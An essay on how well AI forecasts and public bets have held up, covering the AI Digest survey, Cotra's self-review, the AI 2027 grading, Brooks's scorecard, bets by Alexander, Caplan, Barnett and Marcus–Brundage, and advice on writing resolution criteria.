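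Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of about 81% of the ranges contained it, which is almost ideal. On revenue, only 58% did. The revenue forecasts were therefore overconfident as well as too low, although a single year's revenue is only one event, and one surprise can make everyone's forecast wrong at once.

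Respondents did worse on four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. OpenAI raised its ratings for hacking, weapons such as biological ones, and the ability to act autonomously. The median forecasts for these had been 60%, 30% and 65%, which give a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Nobody could score the fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

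People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark forecasts as people who expected them later. The later group's average was slightly higher, at 0.059 against −0.014, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time. These scores are therefore no reason to think either group is more likely to be right about AGI.

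One reason the survey could not settle the dispute is that few respondents had very long timelines. Since 90% expected human-level machines by 2040, the "late" group consisted largely of people who expected them in the 2030s. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who expect AGI in 2060.

The other reason would apply even to a perfect sample. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ mainly about how much one can infer from benchmark scores, and that someone can expect AI to do very well on benchmarks and still put AGI decades away. High scores then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely favor either side, however accurate the forecasts turn out to be.

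### Cotra's review of her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 model based on the computing power of the brain, came third in the survey. Her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence is useful because it covers one person's forecasts on both kinds of question. She entered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3.

Cotra overestimated the scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath, but forecast revenue of about $17 billion when the result was about $30.5 billion. She noted that this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical usefulness. She first suspected that she had mistakenly forecast total revenue for the year instead of December's revenue multiplied by 12. The total was about $17 billion, so by that measure her worst forecast would have been her best. But she then realised that she must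 have reached her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure by an expected growth rate, and she withdrew the excuse.

Her forecasts for 2026 went wrong much faster. On 14 January, when AI could complete programming tasks of about five hours half the time, she predicted that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress had sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

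Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives her new guess as more than 100 hours by December. In January she had put the chance of exceeding 40 hours at only about 20%. She admitted the error ten months before the deadline and explained what had changed her mind. But she also doubted that METR, where she now works, could build enough long tasks to measure such a result, so nobody may ever be able to score the new forecast.

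Anyone grading Cotra's revenue forecast for 2026 also has to choose between her dollar figure and her growth multiple. She gave a median of $110 billion and described it as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. The dollar figure should count, since she offered it as her forecast, but the difference is large enough to change whether the forecast is graded as good or poor.

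### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters who grade themselves have more choices of this kind, and they make those choices knowing the results. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast the quantity had changed relative to the scenario. If the scenario had a quantity rising by 10 points in a year and it rose by 5, the pace was 50%.

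*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives an overall pace of about 65%, calculated by averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaging the categories. Averaging all the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to give that category less weight because they thought it less important than what the AI could do.

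That is a sensible reason, and a footnote gives the alternatives, but the choice greatly affects the forecast. In the scenario, which was published in April 2025, the takeover of AI research starts 21 months after publication and finishes 33 months after. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives the new dates.

| Pace | How the authors got it | Takeover of AI research begins | It ends |
|---|---|---|---|
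| 65% | Average of categories, February 2026 | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | Average of predictions, February 2026 | August 2027 | end of 2028 |
| 84% | Median of predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 70–90% | Second grading, August 2026 | March to October 2027 | April 2028 to March 2029 |

The same predictions and data can produce final dates almost a year apart. (The authors then added further delay, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.) It is hard to say which choice would have suited them. A fast pace would have made the scenario look better, but a slow pace supported the later timelines both men had adopted by February.

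They also had to decide what counted as their prediction. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. They reported both figures. A strict grader would use the graph, because that is what readers saw, while someone checking whether the underlying reasoning was sound would use the model.

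The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was the hardest forecast to score. After METR's trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start, so there appeared to have been no progress. Suppose it had first put the speed-up at 10% and expected it to reach 30%, but later decided that it had gone from 0% to 10%. The final level would be no higher than the original starting estimate, even though the speed-up had grown by half the expected amount. The AI Futures Project said in reply to a comment that its method was "arguably" too harsh here.

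Predictions made in words left even more room for interpretation. The authors judged most of them on schedule, but admitted that some had already been true when they published the scenario. They had also imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most about two months. One reader thought the prediction that companies would frequently update their models deserved a B or B−, because the authors hadn't defined "frequently".

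When the team graded the scenario again in August 2026, the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. AI had improved quickly since the previous grading, but the team had also changed the list of predictions. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and graded the speed-up inside AI companies separately from the speed-up outside them. One of the removed predictions was that the score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what the scenario expected. Removing that prediction raised the average, though removing the computing predictions probably lowered it.

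Dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but less so for grading the scenario, because old misses still count against it. The team could have served both purposes by also publishing the August figure for the February list of predictions. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress and how much from a different set of questions.

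The team's largest error in August was on public concern about AI. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though survey results on public concern had not changed. That may be true, but the explanation deserves some suspicion. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated the same measure by a factor of three, which suggests that people who follow AI closely tend to exaggerate how much everyone else thinks about it.

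### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded his own predictions for longer than anyone else in the dispute. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has not changed their wording or dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

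One of his predictions was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than accept that the prediction had failed. The category is for things that seem to have happened early but differ from what companies had promised.

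Brooks has a case, because in 2018 companies were promising cars that would need no human help, and Waymo's cars sometimes need guidance from remote staff. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at once that they blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open. Brooks adds that the cars often choose their own pick-up and drop-off points, unlike a human taxi driver.

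However, his 2018 prediction did not mention remote help, and he created the category seven years later, when he needed it. By then, a passenger in San Francisco could order a taxi and ride in it with nobody at the wheel, which most people would call a driverless taxi.

His next review makes the grade harder to defend. Brooks had also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) relaxed the definition for that prediction to count services with remote operators. This concession did not endanger the prediction, because Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and hoped to reach ten in 2026. If the relaxed definition also applied to the 2032 prediction, that one would be wrong by about eight years. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how often its cars need help. A car that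 needs it once every few miles, as Brooks believes Waymo's do, is much less driverless than one that needs it once a month.

Another of his grades depends on an even looser reading. Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. He counts large language models as that advance. His timing was excellent, and he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are deep learning, so a strict grader could say the prediction has not yet come true.

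Most of Brooks's predictions are also easy to get right because they give only an earliest date. "No earlier than 2027" is correct if the event happens in 2027, in 2060 or never. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He marks the prediction as correct but admits it was probably "wildly optimistic". He deserves credit for making it when many people thought he was too gloomy, but a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every technology would have almost as good a record without telling us anything useful. The tournament's no-change rule did well for much the same reason.

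Gary Marcus's record has this weakness too. Marcus says in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. That is 94%, about what high confidence should mean. His first new prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. If few do, he will deserve little credit for being right. To learn more from the 2025 list, we would need the probabilities that someone with short timelines gave the same 17 statements.

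### Impressive and useful

Dwarkesh Patel remarked that AI was becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. These records can help test both claims.

The first holds up fairly well for 2025. The AI Digest respondents, who mostly had short timelines, were close on most benchmarks. AI 2027 overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, and Cotra somewhat overestimated it on nearly everything, but nobody on that side was wildly wrong. The superforecasters of 2022 had greatly underestimated progress. Still, respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so people in both camps expected this rate of progress.

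The evidence on usefulness is mixed. Revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly double what the AI Digest respondents had forecast, although the outdated starting figure explains about half of that miss. Even AI 2027 was slightly low, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion. But AI sped up programming and research by less than AI 2027 had predicted. Revenue can grow faster than usefulness because a company can add customers even if each of them gains only a little.

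Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports Patel, with revenue as a possible counterexample. That seems too favourable, because revenue was the survey's only direct measure of how useful customers found AI, and the result counted against his remark. None of these records includes a revenue forecast from someone with very long timelines, so they cannot show that AI became useful at the rate such people predicted. On this evidence, the second half of Patel's remark is unproven, and it is wrong if usefulness means what customers will pay for.

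Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a better comparison, because they cover both event planning and mathematics. She was about 80% confident that by the end of the year AI would be able to organise a birthday party for 20 children but not a wedding for 100 guests. She was as confident that it would solve the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad but not write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI passed her upper limit in mathematics well before December by solving some of the most famous problems in the field. If it still can't organise the wedding on 31 December, Patel's distinction will have passed a test that Cotra wrote down before anyone knew either result.

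## Bets whose terms were fixed in advance

Forecasters have less room to grade themselves generously when they bet than when they score their own predictions, because an opponent has agreed to the wording and wants to be paid.

### Five scenes for an image generator

In 2022, image generators could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and later co-wrote AI 2027, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear "with a few months of future research". A commenter named Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

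In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would run five prompts through the best image model available, generating ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

The table shows how different judges scored the models. Surge AI is a company that pays people to evaluate the output of AI systems.

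| Scene | Imagen, September 2022, scored by Alexander | Imagen, September 2022, scored by Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024, scored by Surge AI | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025, confirmed by Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
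| Digital art: child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | Yes | Raters split evenly | No | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but he applied the rule that depended on his own judgment loosely. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a hat, and argued that the farmer was harder to draw as a robot. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, which failed because its farmer stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. He applied the limit of ten images exactly. Another Google model, PARTI, drew a third scene correctly on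 its eleventh attempt, so he scored the model 2 out of 5.

Readers objected, and Surge AI asked ten raters to judge the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but they split five to five on the llama, partly because the bell looked like a globe. The company also showed the pictures to people who had not seen the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the basketball player was a farmer or that the building was a cathedral. Alexander could not have run this check on himself, because he knew what the pictures were supposed to show. When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a much smaller difference than the one between Alexander's scores of 3 and 0.

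Surge AI called itself optimistic about AI and expected models to pass soon, so it had no sceptical motive for ruling against Alexander. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

When Surge AI repeated the exercise in January 2024, DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, but failed on all 30 images of the other scenes. Users of a prediction market had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023, and some of them were furious. The rule of ten attempts made the test easier than it looks, because a model only had to draw a scene correctly once, not reliably. A model that draws a scene correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

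In June 2025 ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, though he counted the basketball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint. Alexander needed three correct scenes to win, so the colour of the ball could not change the result.

Alexander won the bet, which had a three-year deadline, but his original forecast was too optimistic. He had expected the problems to last a few months, and by his own later scoring no model drew three of the scenes until late 2024.

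Vitor's claim that drawing these scenes was as hard as building human-level AI did worse. If it were true, ChatGPT 4o would be human-level AI, which hardly anybody believes. Anyone who made that claim now has to withdraw it or say that five scenes were never enough to test it. Astral Codex Ten ends by asking Vitor for the $100 and doesn't record a reply.

Alexander concluded that "real understanding" is only the matching of deeper patterns. The bet could not establish that, because its terms let him use any image model, including one built on the entirely new approach that some of his commenters had said AI would need to follow such prompts. He also reported that 4o failed on a longer prompt involving a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He explained the failure by comparing the model to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once. He admitted that he could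 not prove this, but it could be tested by checking whether a model that can draw in stages and check its work does better, as his explanation implies it should.

### Caplan's exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his latest midterm exam in labour economics. Caplan, who had won his previous 24 bets, argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria".

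Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, bet against Caplan. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade the answers as if a student had written them. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Barnett wins if it earns an A or A− on at least five. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. Because Caplan grades the exams and also stands to lose, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out an exam and substitute an older one.

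OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later, and it got an A on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it 66 points, where an A starts at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73. They graded different sets of answers, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Caplan clearly wasn't marking GPT-4 down to protect his money.

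He looked for an excuse at first, suspecting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post about the exam, which included model answers. Friends who knew the subject told him that there was no new training data, so he dropped the idea and wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me."

Caplan had expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it has a 7 in 64 chance of at least five As in six, or about 11%. After GPT-4, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which leaves Barnett with 85–90%. To move from 11% to 85–90%, he must have treated a single exam as evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 45 to 75. The hedgehogs in Tetlock's studies changed their minds far less when they were wrong.

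However, Caplan did not concede, and the bet still appears to be open. One A is not enough to settle it, and Barnett himself was unsure whether GPT-4 could earn five A's.

Caplan's wider view hardly changed. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he still compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He also scoffs at the idea of an AI catastrophe. Under the bet described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he paid an opponent $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

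This is consistent, since exam grades are weak evidence of how quickly firms will reorganise around AI. But his base-rate argument applied to all of AI, not just to exams. After GPT-4 he called AI "the exception that proves the rule". If AI is an exception on exams, it may also be one in the economy, so he had reason to trust the 95% figure less everywhere.

### Seven milestones for 2026 and 2030

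Nine months before betting on AI against Caplan, Barnett had taken the sceptical side of another bet. A forum post in April 2022 put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years at more than 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this estimate strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would be met by a set deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. The right-hand column gives Barnett's later verdict on each milestone.

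| Milestone | Barnett in retrospect |
|---|---|
| An average of over 80% on every task in MMLU | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | AI would easily get there if the trend lasted three and a half more years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
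| Over 80% on competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Programs could pass its tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | A former competitor may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at nearly human speed | Probably a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over that distance in their lives |

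Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett was surprised that more people did not accept, but commenters pointed out that the offer was unattractive to the people it was aimed at. Someone who took the 2030 bet and won would earn 33% in almost eight years, or about 4% a year, and by then money might no longer matter. Caplan's bets on the end of the world avoid this last problem because the optimist pays first.

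The first result against Barnett came within three months, when Google's Minerva model solved about half of the MATH problems. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for 2030. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 was released, although he did not think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on each of its 57 subjects. Barnett thought he could now win only on a technicality, which would not be interesting. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both men paid.

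Barnett said his bet had been "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with long timelines. Part of the problem was that he needed at least six of the seven events not to happen, which can be a poor bet even when each event is unlikely. If each had an independent 20% chance of happening by the deadline, there would be a 42% chance of at least two happening. At 30% each, the chance would be 67%. The milestones were not in fact independent, since better language models would help with several at once.

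Barnett's comment that MATH was easy resembles a defence common among Tetlock's experts, that the test was flawed. The comment could be checked, because anyone could download the problems and see that many needed only routine calculation, but he downloaded them only after Minerva's result. He said at the time that he had learned more about the dataset than about AI, and that his median forecast for AGI had moved by only a few years. A commenter who disagreed offered to replace MATH with a harder test at the same odds, but Barnett declined because he knew of no good substitute. If AI had done well on MATH mainly because the problems were easy, it should have taken much longer to do well on hard mathematics. AI won olympiad gold in July 2025, before the earlier of the two deadlines, and *hurtling through 2026*, a forum post, reports that several systems got perfect scores a year later.

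### Why losing did not mean AGI by 2029

After Barnett conceded, a commenter argued that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, which gave a range of three to seven years from 2022. That meant 2025 to 2029, far earlier than his median of 2047. Barnett refused. He said that his date for an AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years, while his date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He could imagine very impressive software changing the world slowly because of regulation or war.

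Barnett had already drawn this distinction when he announced the two bets. He said then that there was "a huge gap" between benchmark scores and large economic effects, and that he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. He took that bet because, at 3 to 1, it was worth taking with any chance of winning above 25%.

Suppose AI had a 95% chance of meeting at least two milestones by 2030 if short timelines were right, and a 55% chance if long timelines were. Meeting two then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7 in favor of short timelines, so a reader who gave them 25% should move to 37%. If AI had met no more than one, the ratio would have been 5 ÷ 45, or 0.11, and the reader should have dropped to about 4%. Barnett and Besiroglu's loss was therefore only weak evidence against long timelines, although a win would have been strong evidence for them. Losing so early was more surprising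 than losing at all, and moving a median by 23 years was a substantial update.

The offer also did not directly contradict the post it answered. The post's author had put the chance of dangerous AI at just over 30%, while the 3 to 1 bet made sense only for someone more than 75% confident that AI would meet two milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should be much more confident that AI would meet them.

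After the olympiad gold medal, AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but it had not clearly met the two that depended on the physical world, the dishwasher and Tesla milestones. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use is even close to 1% as productive as a person. A dishwashing robot need not be humanoid, but the remark fits Barnett's view that he was right about the dishwasher milestone. How much this reassures people with long timelines depends on why they hold that view. One commenter had objected in 2022 that an AI could take over every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

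### A bet that says what a win would mean

Fixed terms made it hard to dispute who had won. Alexander withdrew a premature claim, Barnett and Besiroglu paid before they had to, and Caplan admitted that he would probably lose. The terms did not cover what anyone should conclude about AGI, and the bettors and their readers kept disagreeing about that. Barnett explained that he and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because people who expected a sudden leap in AI and people who expected gradual change could both accept them. Events that both sides can accept tend to reveal little about the larger dispute. A bet on an outcome that matters in itself, such as the one on 15% growth in US output per person in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), is more informative but may not be settled until after the end of 2033.

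On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out ten tasks for AI in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Both men also agreed that this would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
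| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

To win, Brundage needs AI to manage at least two of the four hardest tasks, even if it manages all the others. If he loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Those odds favour Brundage only if he is more than 91% confident of winning. But both men promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. At one point, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

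They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on robotics hardware. After they signed, a mathematician raised concerns about the proofs task, and they clarified the terms to limit it to proofs that build on results already available in a computer-checkable form. An AI must now convert 20 proofs out of 20. That is still demanding, because a system that converts 95% of proofs would have only a 36% chance of a perfect score.

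Marcus is ahead so far. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that Marcus was right to predict that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, though Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading task. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". But he is a party to the bet, and a panel of judges will decide it. Under the terms, a task also counts as solved if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is relevant to the discovery task, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video games, but the judges might reasonably decide that neither is enough.

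A bet also binds only people who accept it. Marcus says that Elon Musk quietly moved a prediction of superhuman AI from 2025 to 2027 and ignored two offers to bet $1 million on it.

Marcus and Brundage agreed on what it would mean if AI could do eight of the tasks, but not seven. If AI can do seven at the end of 2027, Marcus will win, even though the result will be much closer to Brundage's prediction than to the "approximately zero" tasks AI could do in September 2026.

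## Writing resolution criteria that still hold after the result

A resolution criterion settles whether an event happened, but most of the disputes described so far were about what the event meant. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The answer was a clear no, but most people with short timelines and most with long ones would have predicted that, so the result gave neither side much reason to change its mind. A good pre-registered forecast states both how to judge whether the event happened and how much each side will change its view in response.

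Many public claims about AGI are too vague to check against later results. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, so no later finding could show that either was wrong.

### Eight things to write down

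Each item in the table closes off an excuse that someone could otherwise use after the result.

| Item | What to write | The excuse it closes off |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The task, the score that counts as success, and the AI's set-up | "That was never the real test" |
| Deadline | The last day on which the event counts | "Right, but early" |
| Data source | One named data series, test or website | Picking the most convenient figure |
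| Judge | A named person with no stake, and a deputy | Grading oneself generously |
| Unclear cases | A rule for near misses, revised data and partial success | "It almost happened" |
| Lost source | A substitute, or a rule for cancelling | Cancelling when the answer looks unwelcome |
| Probabilities | How likely each side thinks the event is, on its own view and on the rival one | Remembering a different forecast |
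| Promised change | What each side will believe after either outcome | "It doesn't mean very much" |

Criteria need to describe the forecast event in more detail than people usually give. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around it, so a forecast that "AI will pass 90%" could have been judged right or wrong. It also helps to require that a single system do everything the forecast describes. By OpenAI's account, which the AGI Society cites, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the company's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra was used to formalise and check it. A supporter of Brockman's claim who credited Astra with the whole proof would be combining the abilities of two systems.

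### The terms of a bet on economic growth

The August 2026 bet on explosive growth is a good model for the first six items. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the name and code of the official data series they will use.

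Two of the clauses came from a public exchange over the terms, and each protects the side that posted it. Moll's clause requires measuring growth from the previous peak, to exclude recoveries from a recession. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 99 within a year, it would have grown by more than 16% that year, but people would still be slightly poorer than before the recession. MacAskill's clause allows only humans in the population figure. If officials ever began counting AI systems as people, output per "person" could fall sharply even during a boom.

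The bettors also agreed on how to handle close calls. Statisticians revise their first estimate of each quarter's growth as more data arrive, so a reported 15.1% could later become 14.8%. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the third estimate. Revisions made after the bet is settled won't reopen it.

The bettors have not yet chosen the neutral arbiter who will decide the bet if the result is disputed or the government abandons the series. By the time they need one, both sides will probably know what the dispute is about and which candidates would favour them. Nobody is holding the stakes, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations.

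The terms also reveal little about what the bettors believe. At 4 to 1, the bet is worth taking for anyone on the fast-growth side who gives fast growth more than a 20% chance, and for anyone on the other side who gives it less. MacAskill and Moll might put the chance at 21% and 19%, or at 70% and 1%. Unless they state those numbers and commit in advance to what each would conclude from losing, the result can't show how wrong the loser was.

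### When the source disappears

Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "persuasion" from medium to high, where "persuasion" meant the danger that its models could manipulate people. The median estimate was 40%. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework in April 2025, and the question ended with no answer.

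Cancelling such a question can distort a forecaster's record if the source is more likely to disappear before one answer than before another. Suppose the true chance of a "high" rating was 40%, and that a company would drop the category half the time if it was about to give that rating, but only 10% of the time otherwise. Only 27% of the remaining questions would resolve to "high", so a forecaster who correctly said 40% would look too alarmed. There is no sign that OpenAI dropped the category for this reason, but a drafter cannot rule out this possibility in advance when the company being judged also controls the source.

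The organisers could have kept the question resolvable by writing that, if OpenAI dropped the category, a named outside expert would apply the category's old definition to the published evidence. That judgment would have been less certain than an official rating, but it would have given the forecasters a result to learn from.

### Judges and partial credit

Some quantities have no official source, so a judge has to produce the answer. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about how much the world will spend on training AI in an average year between 2024 and 2040, as a multiple of 2023 spending. It resolves by the best estimate of a "resolution council". Using a council lets drafters ask about important quantities that nobody publishes, but the drafter should fix the members, or at least the way of choosing them, at the start.

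A forecaster is a poor choice to judge their own predictions, and so is an assistant they can ask to redo the scoring. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster scored ten of their own predictions in August with a lot of help from two AI models. This takes little effort and may be accurate, but a forecaster can also keep rewording the question until a model gives the answer they want. A registration that relies on an AI judge should therefore name the model and include the exact prompt.

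Partial credit gives a grader wide discretion over the final score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, grades its own predictions and never edits their original wording. It counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, three as misses and five as "partials", which were right in direction but failed a specific condition. The score is therefore 20% if partials count for nothing and 45% if they count for half. The report publishes both kinds of total and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials. A forecaster who publishes only one kind should say which before the year begins.

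The formula for combining many forecasts into one score should also be fixed in advance. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* argues for this because someone who already knows the results can usually find a formula that favours their preferred side. It adds that the outcomes of questions on one topic tend to be correlated, so treating them as independent makes a lead look more significant than it is.

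### Criteria that drift away from the idea

Criteria can remain clear but no longer measure what people wanted to know. The easier of Metaculus' two questions about general AI, written in 2020, is when a single system will meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could meet. One is to score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. Another is to learn Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. A third is to reliably pass the kind of conversation test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.

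Nobody holds that contest any more. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a forum post from 2023, reconstructs the 2018 format from archived pages. Four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes a round, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. If a bot were indistinguishable from a person, each judge would have to guess, and the chance of fooling at least two of the four would be 11 in 16, or about 69%. The bot would fail almost a third of the time, so the question needs to give a number for "reliably".

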